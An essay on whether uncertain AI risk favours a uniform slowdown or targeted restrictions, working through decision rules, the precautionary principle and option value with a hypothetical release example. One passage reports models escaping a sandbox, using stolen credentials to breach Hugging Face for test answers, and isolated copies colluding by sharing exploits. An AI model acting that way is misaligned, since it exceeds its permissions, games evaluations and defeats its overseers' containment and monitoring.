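# Uncertain Risk in AI Deployment: Slowing Down or Targeted Caution

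## The choice between slowing everything and restricting the dangerous part

AI developers, and the governments that oversee them, often have to decide how far to develop and deploy a new model before anyone knows how dangerous it is. They face an uncertain risk, which is a possible harm whose probability, size or mechanism nobody knows well enough to give one trusted figure. They can respond in two broad ways. A uniform slowdown reduces the rate or amount of AI development or deployment, whatever the use. Targeted caution restricts only the capabilities, users, uses or actions that seem to carry the danger, and lets the rest go ahead. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, because they have the shortest track record.

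A slowdown holds back many harmless uses of AI, such as translation and bookkeeping, along with the ones people fear. A targeted restriction protects people only if the decision-maker has correctly identified the danger. How much each weakness matters depends on what is unknown.

### Unknown odds and unknown harms

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. Insurers have this kind of knowledge about house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to any such group. A new frontier model is mostly a case of uncertainty. It has predecessors, but their record is weak evidence about it because they lacked the new capabilities that make it worrying.

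Decision theorists use a similar vocabulary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), a decision is "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly available, as when someone can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Strictly, only textbook dice and coins have known odds, so treating a real decision as one under risk simplifies it. This does little damage for a machine part with a long, well-documented failure record. It is much less safe for a new type of part whose failure rate experts have to estimate, and a frontier model resembles the new part.

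Ignorance is a deeper problem than uncertainty because it covers harms that nobody has thought of. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's review of a century of health and environmental hazards, includes examples of both. Before 1974, nobody could estimate the probability that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once common in refrigerators) would damage the ozone layer, because nobody had considered that they might. Antibiotics in animal feed have been a case of uncertainty since 1969, because people know the feed could lead to resistance to those antibiotics in humans but don't know how likely that is. Asbestos moved from ignorance to known risk. The Agency counts the cancer mesothelioma as a surprise before 1959 and asbestos disease as a known risk from 1965.

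The Agency also matches each state of knowledge to a kind of action. When a risk is known, as with asbestos dust, it recommends removing the exposure. When a risk is uncertain, it recommends reducing the exposure before the odds are known. Under ignorance there is no particular exposure to reduce, so it suggests long-term monitoring, suspicion of chemicals that persist or build up in living things, and a variety of technologies so that no single one becomes a monopoly. Because a targeted restriction needs a known target, ignorance strengthens the case for broader restraint, but only if the extra time turns something up, and much of what the Agency recommends is monitoring and hedging, which can go on while a technology spreads.

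An analysis can look complete and still leave out possibilities that nobody involved has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness. Their example is a stylised version of an Australian decision from the 1920s about an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. A conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting the plants by hand. The decision table has one column for the moth eating the cactus and another for it failing to. It has no column for the moth becoming a pest itself and eating native plants, and no row for using a targeted chemical. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but some other pest controls introduced in Australia ended badly, and a similar table for those would have looked just as complete. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can foresee that they will become aware of more possibilities, even when they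 cannot foresee which ones. This is one reason to care about option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

Most published odds of an AI catastrophe are judgements made under uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) defends regulation partly by citing a survey in which, by Tokson's account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. *AI Snake Oil*, a publication by computer scientists sceptical of such forecasts, objects that no past event is similar enough to ground the number, and that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson responds by splitting the forecast into parts that do have precedents (machines that outdo people at narrow tasks, systems that pursue the wrong goal, species that drive out weaker ones)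 and multiplying the estimates. This gives the figure some basis, but it does not produce known odds, because each factor is also a judgement and the errors compound when the estimates are multiplied.

Studies can disagree widely even in a mature field. In the 2010 *Nature* article *Keep it complex*, the science policy researcher Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies, yet many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none. A decision-maker who read only one of them would have felt well informed without seeing this disagreement.

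Knight himself made less of the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds than later writers have. He thought that in a truly isolated decision, people form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other odds, whether or not the odds can be measured. Few decisions are isolated, because gains and losses partly cancel over a lifetime, but Knight made an exception for a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Releasing a model that might do irreversible harm looks much like that kind of decision. Decision theorists still dispute whether a best guess should be treated the same as known odds in such cases.

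### Developing, using and releasing a model

It also matters which step the caution applies to. Development covers training and testing a model. Internal use means the company's own staff working with the model, for instance to write code or help build its successor. Release gives customers or the public access. "Deployment" can mean either of the last two. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses "internal deployment" for use within the developing company, and expects the most advanced future systems to be used there first. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider may never release a model, and lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that their developers apparently used before release. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, Fist and Khan say internal use usually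 starts weeks to months before release.

A model can do harm before anyone releases it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research prototype. The models used an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had never meant to release the prototype, so a rule against releasing it would not have prevented the break-in.

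Fist and Khan also report that separate running copies of the models, which were supposed to be sealed off, found ways to communicate, exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared the exploits they had found. A safety assessment that looked at one copy at a time would have had no category for this behavior.

A policy can also restrict internal use severely and release hardly at all. Willison (2026) posted a proposal under which the company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else got access to it. The argument was that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no company would gain a dangerous lead. The inference is shaky, because rivals could use the model to overtake its maker. The proposal was aimed at companies that say they want a slowdown, which its author does not. Still, the policy is coherent, and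 it shows that a call to "hold the model back" is incomplete unless it specifies which step to restrict, such as internal use or release.

### Speed, scope and margin

At each of these steps, a decision-maker can vary the speed, scope and safety margin. Speed is how fast capabilities advance or access widens. Scope is which uses and users a restriction covers. Safety margin is extra strength, distance or time beyond what the expected conditions require.

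A uniform slowdown reduces the speed of all AI work, while targeted caution relies mainly on restricting only the dangerous part. In a September 2026 statement, available from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI asked for something close to a uniform slowdown. They said laboratories should pace their work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. In 2026 policy usage, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without a full halt.

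Governments can combine the two approaches. Nolan describes how US officials handled GPT-5.6 after they judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had to limit speed by delaying the full rollout and limit scope by splitting the model into restricted tiers. The Anthropic models, by contrast, were unavailable to everyone for several weeks. Fist and Khan propose another combination, to be used if needed. Government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, slow those, and steer the freed talent and computing power into safety research and into spreading existing AI through the economy. In their view, total innovation need not fall. That depends on how well researchers and chips transfer to the new work, which Fist and Khan leave largely open.

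Of the three, margin is the most familiar to engineers and the least discussed in AI policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the standard cases. Builders often make a bridge strong enough for two or three times the heaviest load they predict. Food toxicologists traditionally set the highest permitted human dose at a hundredth of the dose, per kilogram of body weight, that did no observable harm to laboratory animals. Engineers also place several barriers in a row, but these may not fail independently. Three safety valves that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together more often than once in a billion, because one fire in the factory hall can destroy all three.

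Safety margins are appealing under uncertainty because they also protect against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. An AI developer might, for example, stop widening access well below the level at which tests first show trouble, or test for longer than the schedule requires. The analogy with bridge engineering is limited, though, because a bridge engineer measures load and strength in the same unit and can say what "three times" means. Many AI dangers have no such unit, so a developer who promises a wide margin may be unable to say how wide it is.

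Governments can prepare without slowing or restricting anything yet. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss a paper in which Winter and Bullock argue that governments should aggressively build institutional capacity now because the capabilities and risks of transformative AI are so uncertain.

### An example in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it. All benefits and harms are in the same units, and the figures are invented.

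| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Benefit of releasing the whole model | 1.2 units |
| Size of the irreversible harm, if it happens | 50 units |
| Probability that release causes the harm | either 0% or 4%, each equally likely |
| Share of the expected harm that runs through one function | 90% |
| Share of the benefit that this function supplies | 10% |

Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The developer can release everything, hold everything until more is known, or release everything except the one function.

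Several of these figures are easier to dispute than they look. The developer does not know whether the model is safe or dangerous, and calling the two "equally likely" is a judgement that someone else could reasonably decline to make. Even the dangerous version would most probably do no harm on release. The 4% is fixed, but in practice developers can change the odds by how they train and guard a model, as Amodei (2026) insists in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The split between the function and the rest assumes that somebody has located the danger correctly. The table also omits harms that nobody has imagined and the downsides of waiting.

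### The questions to answer

The choice became a practical policy question in 2026. US officials began to suspend and restrict frontier models that summer. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development. By September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace, though his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) ruled out a halt to training.

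A developer or government in this position has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. When nobody trusts the probabilities, what rule should decide: the best guess, the worst case, or something in between?
2. Will more come from learning by waiting, through time and research without wider use, or from learning by doing, which requires building or using the technology?
3. Is the danger separable, so that a developer can cut it off without giving up most of the benefits, and how would anyone find out?
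4. What does delay cost, and who pays?
5. How can a developer make a targeted restriction hold, both for a model that answers questions and for an agent that takes actions on its own?
6. If the frontier as a whole has to slow down, who must slow, by how much, and who checks?
7. Which results should serve as triggers, fixed in advance, that tighten or relax a restriction when somebody observes them?
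8. Given those answers, when does uncertainty favour a uniform slowdown, and when does it favour targeted caution?

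## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are not trusted

The most common rule for choosing between gambles is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and taking the option with the highest total. Under this rule, uncertainty about a danger is not in itself a reason to go slowly, though people often treat it as one.

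For the hypothetical developer, the chance of the 50-unit harm is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, so it averages 2%. The expected harm is therefore 1.0 unit, and a full release is worth 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, compared with 0 for holding the model back. These values would be the same if the developer knew from thousands of similar releases that the chance was exactly 2%. A developer who must decide once and maximises expected value therefore releases the model whether or not the odds are in doubt.

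The sum depends on the assumption that the versions are equally likely. Decision theorists call this the principle of insufficient reason, which says to treat possibilities as equally probable when you have no information about them. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because someone with no information has no reason to believe the odds are equal. If the developer put 70% on the dangerous version, the average would be 2.8% and a full release would be worth −0.2. So uncertainty by itself favors neither release nor caution, but the probabilities assigned to each version can decide between them.

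Some decisions can be made without the weights. Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis for "bounded uncertainty", where analysts know only that a probability or a benefit lies within some range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator can go ahead without a more precise estimate. For the developer, a full release breaks even at a 2.4% chance of harm, which is inside the range of 0% to 4%, so the test doesn't settle whether to release. Releasing everything except the one dangerous function keeps a benefit of 1.08 and a tenth of the expected harm, so it breaks even at 21.6%, well above the range. Removing the function gives up 0.12 of benefit, which the reduction in expected harm outweighs at any probability above about 0.27%.

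### When doubt about the odds does matter

Only the average probability matters in this example, because expected harm rises in proportion to it. But some harms rise faster than exposure to their cause. A hospital can treat ten poisoning victims about as well as one, but not a thousand. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of attacks a model makes possible. Two certain attacks would cause 4 units of harm. An even chance of zero or four attacks would cause either 0 or 16 units, an average of 8. The expected number of attacks is two in both cases, but the expected harm is twice as high in the uncertain one.

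When harm grows faster than the number of users, even a developer with no special dislike of uncertainty also has a reason to release less of everything. If the developer's 1.0 unit of expected harm grew with the square of the number of users, a release to half of them would bring 0.6 of benefit and 0.25 of harm. The net benefit would be 0.35, compared with 0.2 from a full release.

Thick tails are a more dramatic reason. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses the term for estimates in which the probability of ever more extreme outcomes falls towards zero more slowly than exponentially. We can learn little about extremes from experience of ordinary conditions, so a sound estimate of them stays wide even after an analyst has used all the data. Weitzman's example is the warming that a doubling of greenhouse gases might eventually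 cause. Pooling 22 studies gave about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for methane and other gases that the heat would release, Weitzman worked with a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and described these figures as wildly uncertain.

Such tails matter because each larger, rarer harm can add as much to expected harm as the one before. The 50-unit harm at 2% adds 1.0 to the developer's expected harm. A harm ten times as large and a tenth as likely, 500 units at 0.2%, adds another 1.0, which lowers the expected value of a full release from 0.2 to −0.8. A 5,000-unit harm at 0.02% adds 1.0 more, and so on without end. With a thin tail, the additions would shrink quickly and the analyst could safely ignore the rest. Removing the dangerous function doesn't solve the problem, because if it removes 90% of each harm, every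 further step still adds 0.1. Someone who believes in a tail like this therefore has a real argument for a halt over a targeted restriction.

Critics answer that a thick tail produces an infinite expected loss only if the possible damage has no ceiling. Weitzman's model also needs a limit, set by a figure like the value economists place on a statistical life, but for civilisation or the natural world. The policy conclusion depends heavily on the size of that figure. For AI, the ceiling is much higher if every future generation counts than if only people now alive do. Delay could also have a thick tail, if AI would have prevented some other disaster. Both expected losses would then be infinite, and comparing them could not show which option is better. Weitzman's argument still counts against leaving extreme outcomes out of the calculation because they are unlikely, since including them can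 reverse the answer.

Many people also dislike unknown odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by betting on a colour don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know. No single set of probabilities fits those choices. Someone who prefers the known urn for both colours must think black and red each have less than a 50% chance in the other urn, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

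Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that such a person has a whole set of probability distributions in mind, *C*, and judges each option *f* by its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

The person then picks the option with the highest *V*, which is why the rule is called "maxmin expected utility". They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must choose as if by this rule. Most of the conditions are standard. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion, which requires that someone indifferent between two gambles like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge.

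Suppose the developer now refuses to weight the probabilities between 0% and 4%, and judges each option at the worst of them. At 4%, a full release is worth 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, so holding the model is better. The same developer would release if the odds were firmly 2%, so here uncertainty by itself changes the decision. But this uncertainty is no reason to hold everything if the developer can remove the dangerous function, since the restricted release is worth 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.88 even at 4%.

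*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes aversion to unknown odds from risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. A developer who gave the harm one and a half times its usual weight would hold back the model even if the probability of harm were known to be 2%, because 1.2 − 1.5 is −0.3. The two attitudes are easy to confuse in arguments about AI, but better estimates can remove an aversion to unknown odds without changing risk avoidance.

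Uncertainty matters, too, for a developer who can learn which version is true before committing. Everything here concerns one who has to choose first.

### The precautionary principle and its main objection

Environmental law has a rule for acting before the science is complete, called the precautionary principle. The economist Kaivanto reports in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that it has more than twenty definitions, which differ enormously in strength. Under the best-known weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, written by scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, is stronger because it drops the conditions about serious damage and cost and puts the burden of proof on the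 proponent of an activity. Kaivanto also identifies a "super-strong" version that would block a risky activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. No frontier model could pass that test, which Kaivanto notes is stricter than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The weak version defeats the argument that governments must wait for proof, but it does little to settle the choice between slowing all AI and restricting part of it, except that the term "cost-effective" tends to favour the cheaper measure. Kaivanto argues that it is even compatible with a weak "innovation principle", under which regulators must count the benefits lost by blocking a technology. Kaivanto models a regulator who compares the expected loss from wrongly stopping something safe with that from wrongly allowing something harmful. If the evidence can't distinguish safe from harmful at all, the regulator should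 choose the option with the lower expected loss. For the developer's model, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 from wrongly stopping it and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from wrongly allowing it, so the regulator allows it. This matches the expected-value result, including the margin of 0.2. When the evidence is informative and neither mistake is much worse than the other, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

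*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance. Under these versions, a mere possibility of harm to people or nature is enough to require regulation, however weak the evidence and however expensive the rules. But regulation and inaction both carry such risks, so the principle forbids both. It would forbid releasing an AI model that might do harm, and also forbid a delay that might lead to deaths by holding back a medical advance. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one danger at a time, and they notice the losses a new technology causes more readily than the benefits they lose without it.

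This is a good objection to a slogan such as "better safe than sorry". It is weaker against someone who has compared the dangers on both sides and found one much worse. Defenders of strong precaution have tried to say when that comparison is good enough.

### Two attempts to repair strong precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases where it makes sense to plan for the worst. The underlying rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In an example Sunstein quotes, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the odds.

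Gardiner takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains that the cautious option gives up, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Steel's summary of the proposal in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* includes a further condition, that the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe doesn't happen.

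Neither of the developer's precautions fits all of this. Holding back the whole model prevents the catastrophe that release might cause but gives up the entire benefit, and Sunstein thinks the gains at stake with AI, in health, safety and money, are extraordinary. Removing the one function gives up very little but leaves a small chance of the same catastrophe. Gardiner's argument would support a general halt only for someone who thinks new frontier models would add only minor benefits, perhaps because existing models already provide most of what AI can offer.

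Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a measure requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a possible catastrophe, we would choose it under nearly every rule, so the case doesn't show what to do when precaution requires a large sacrifice. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner has found a common core, and argues that precautionary practices, such as those in navigation, don't fall on a single scale from weak to strong.

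Steel's own repair of the principle starts with three things to be specified: a kind of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. Proportionality then limits how they may be specified, through two requirements. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that meet the first requirement, the less costly is better. Steel argues that adding a minimum level of evidence would not be enough, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects can reach that level as well.

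In climate policy, for example, Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* reports that Steel counts severe harm to many millions of people as a catastrophe. He does not count an effective carbon tax as one, at an estimated cost of 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. A principle triggered by catastrophe therefore supports the tax and provides no reason to oppose it.

A general halt on AI is harder to justify under the same test. It is consistent only if it could not plausibly lead to catastrophe itself, and people who expect AI to help stop a pandemic, or who fear that a reckless rival would take the lead, believe it could. A ban on one function passes more easily. It also gives up less (0.12 against 1.2), so the efficiency criterion selects it if both pass. The way the blanks are worded can reverse this choice. If the precaution has to make the catastrophe impossible,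 a restriction that leaves a tenth of the risk doesn't qualify, and only the halt remains.

Manson objects that Steel never defines "catastrophe" or says how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This gap is serious for AI because the dispute is largely about whether the losses from delay belong in the same category as the harms from release. Steel answers the charge of incoherence, but two people could apply the repaired principle carefully and still disagree about a halt for the same reasons as before.

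### What each rule recommends

The table compares the rules on the developer's three options. It also includes minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. The table assumes that removing the function makes the 50-unit harm less likely but not smaller.

| Rule | Release everything | Hold everything | Release all but the function | Choice |
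|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, at 2% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 | Remove the function |
| Maxmin expected utility, 0% to 4% | −0.8 | 0 | 0.88 | Remove the function |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 1.68 | 1.2 | 0.12 | Remove the function |
| Maximin over outcomes | −48.8 | 0 | −48.92 | Hold everything |

Only maximin leads to a general halt, and it is a fragile basis for one. It ranks the restricted release slightly below the full release, because the restrictions give up a little benefit and the same harm remains possible. A halt ranks first only if holding the model carries no risk of disaster. If the halt had even a one-in-a-billion chance of a 50-unit harm, its worst outcome would be −50, and a developer following maximin would release everything.

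To avoid such reversals, the developer has to exclude far-fetched possibilities. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. But deciding what counts as realistic raises the original uncertainty again. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same problem in the debate over whether AI systems can suffer. A rule that protects any system above some probability of sentience is of little use if nobody can say with confidence whether a system is above that probability.

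The choice of rule matters much more when the developer can't remove the function and must either release the model or hold it. Releasing then has the higher expected value, 0.2 compared with 0 for holding. Minimax regret also favours release, because the largest possible shortfall is 0.8 from releasing and 1.2 from holding. A developer who goes by the worst odds in the range, or who follows maximin, holds the model.

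The decision rule also determines how effective a restriction has to be. At average odds, removing the function beats a full release if it eliminates more than 12% of the expected harm, and it beats a halt even if it eliminates none. At the worst odds, it beats a halt only if it eliminates more than 46%. Distrust of the probabilities therefore raises the standard that a targeted restriction must meet to be the better option, though it doesn't directly favour a halt.

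Sunstein has moved some way towards precaution without endorsing maximin in general. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for most regulation, though attractive in special cases. The 2024 article argues that a society that spent heavily on every possible catastrophe with unknown odds might have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening. Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't cost too much. Sunstein also finds strong protective measures reasonable when the catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn would be imprudent, and names AI as one example.

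### Acting on a risk that nobody can quantify

Some critics think probability estimates should not guide AI policy at all, at least for extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and that no reliable theory can supply the odds, as physics helps to do for asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of such an extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in prediction. The 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

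We can't tell whom to believe from track records, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect reliably that this one was worse. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore look excellent for an entire career. A government that multiplies such a figure by billions of lives will find almost any policy justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

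Tokson replies that a ban on acting on controversial beliefs would invalidate much of existing law. Governments already regulate risks such as climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities, although Tokson concedes that AI is more uncertain than either. Tokson recommends maximin where a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and calls California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill with basic safety requirements for frontier developers, a small step in the right direction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly uses Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to justify regulating existential risk from AI without conclusive evidence.

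Narayanan and Kapoor are convincing about the numbers but less convincing about policy. Requiring a measure to help even when the risk is negligible means choosing by the lowest estimate in the range. The developer's targeted restriction fails that test, because at 0% risk it prevents nothing and still causes a loss of 0.12. This rule assumes the best case where maximin assumes the worst, and unreliable forecasts justify it no better than they justify maximin. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgement about the same unprecedented event. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty can be used to argue for restrictions as well as against them. Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle,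 but it is a stronger objection to banning a whole technology than to removing one function.

Tokson is right that a missing probability doesn't rule out regulation, but maximin doesn't support the law in question. Basic safety requirements leave the worst outcome possible, so a regulator who followed maximin would demand a halt. Breakeven analysis is a better defense of modest measures. Two people who put the developer's risk at 0.4% and 4% would disagree about whether to release the model intact or withhold it, but both should remove the dangerous function because both estimates are above the 0.27% breakeven point.

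Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also prefers narrow rules written for particular uses, partly because no risk-management system can prevent a harm that nobody could have known about. Narrow rules are also weak against such harms. The breakeven calculation counts only known dangers and assumes that the restriction works as intended. Under those assumptions, holding back the whole model is the better choice only if the chance of harm exceeds 21.6%.

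## Judging whether waiting or deploying will teach more

So far the developer has had to choose at once, but in practice a developer can often learn more first, either by holding the model back while researchers study it or by releasing it and watching what happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that learning by doing risks irreversibly scaling up a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting delays its potential gains. The better choice depends on how a harm would come to light and whether anyone could still undo the release by then.

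### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked out the value of waiting in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally place some restriction on an activity whose environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

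Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop, now or later. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves both choices open. Nobody yet knows how much each use of the land will be worth, but everyone will know by the second period. A person who ignores this coming information compares the average benefit of developing with the average benefit of preserving. A person who allows for it expects to pick whichever turns out better. Option value is the difference between the two calculations:

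$$OV=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_{\text{develop}},\,B_{\text{preserve}}\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{develop}}],\,\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{preserve}}]\big\}$$

Here each *B* is a future benefit and 𝔼 means the average over what might happen. Option value is never negative, because choosing after seeing the facts can't be worse on average than choosing before. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a firm deciding when to build a factory without knowing what price its product will fetch. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the plain averages anyway.

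If the hypothetical developer must decide now, a full release has an expected value of 0.2. If the developer can first learn whether the model is safe or dangerous, it can release a safe model for a gain of 1.2 and withhold a dangerous one for 0, avoiding a loss of 0.8. Each case has a probability of 0.5, so deciding after learning this has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The option value is the difference, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

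That figure limits how much benefit can be lost by waiting. If delay only reduces the benefit of a model that turns out to be safe, it can use up 0.8 of the 1.2 units before waiting stops being worthwhile, because half of the remaining 0.4 is 0.2. If the developer has to pay for the research whatever the result, the limit is 0.4.

All of this assumes that developers learn something by waiting. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Suppose that testing would catch only half of dangerous models. Waiting is then worth 0.4 before subtracting any losses from the delay, and a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 50% to 33%. If testing would catch none of them, waiting is worth 0.2, the same as releasing immediately, and the developer loses time for nothing. A pause without relevant research has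 no option value unless evidence emerges simply with time.

Waiting is also worth less when a good targeted restriction is available. Releasing everything except the dangerous function is worth 0.98. If the developer later learns whether the model is safe, and releases the function only if it is, the average value rises to 1.04. Holding back the whole model until then also leads to 1.04, but it delays 1.2 units of benefit, while the targeted restriction delays only 0.12. Option value is therefore a reason to hold back the part of the model that is both uncertain and hard to undo, and it supports a general halt only when nobody can identify that part.

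### When the prospect of learning favours acting sooner

Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. Many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how many customers to admit or how quickly to add computing power. For these, expecting to learn more later isn't always a reason to do less now.

The irreversibility effect is economists' term for the tendency to do less now when better information will arrive later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* examines a theorem by the economist Larry Epstein that gives a sufficient condition for it. The future payoff from doing slightly more today depends on what people will later believe, and better information spreads those beliefs out towards "almost certainly safe" and "almost certainly dangerous". According to the theorem, people should do less now if this spreading lowers the average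 payoff, and more if it raises it.

The economists Gollier, Jullien and Treich applied this to a pollutant that builds up while scientists study how harmful it is. Keeping pollution low now makes it easier for society to respond if better science later brings bad news. But better science also makes the future less risky, so society has less reason to save for it and can consume more today. In their basic case, the prospect of learning reduces pollution now only if people's prudence (how much they save because the future is uncertain) is more than twice their risk aversion (how much they dislike the uncertainty itself). With the most common utility function in economics, this holds when relative risk aversion is below 1, but economists often assume higher values.

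*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a compatible result. The effect fails when people care strongly about keeping consumption steady over time, but it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including whenever information is worth more to people who have more flexibility.

The developer's decision meets the ordinary conditions because it is between releasing and holding, and its benefits and harms can be added together. A government deciding how fast AI should spread through an economy can't assume that its decision meets them too. If the government could quickly withdraw a system that went wrong, for instance, expecting to learn would be a reason to let more people use the system now, since any mistake would be brief.

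### When time alone teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which waiting is informative. Every sector begins with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually prove to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random at a rate of λ per year. Each sector using the new technology at that moment has a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, and stuck sectors suffer continuing damage in proportion to the technology's productivity. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

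Society learns from the absence of bad news. As long as no disaster has happened, its belief that one is coming falls according to

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda\,\mu\,(1-\mu)$$

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuses too. They set λ at 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. With those figures, μ falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

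A sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. The gain rises as the technology improves, and the expected loss shrinks as society grows more confident. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage therefore switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates.

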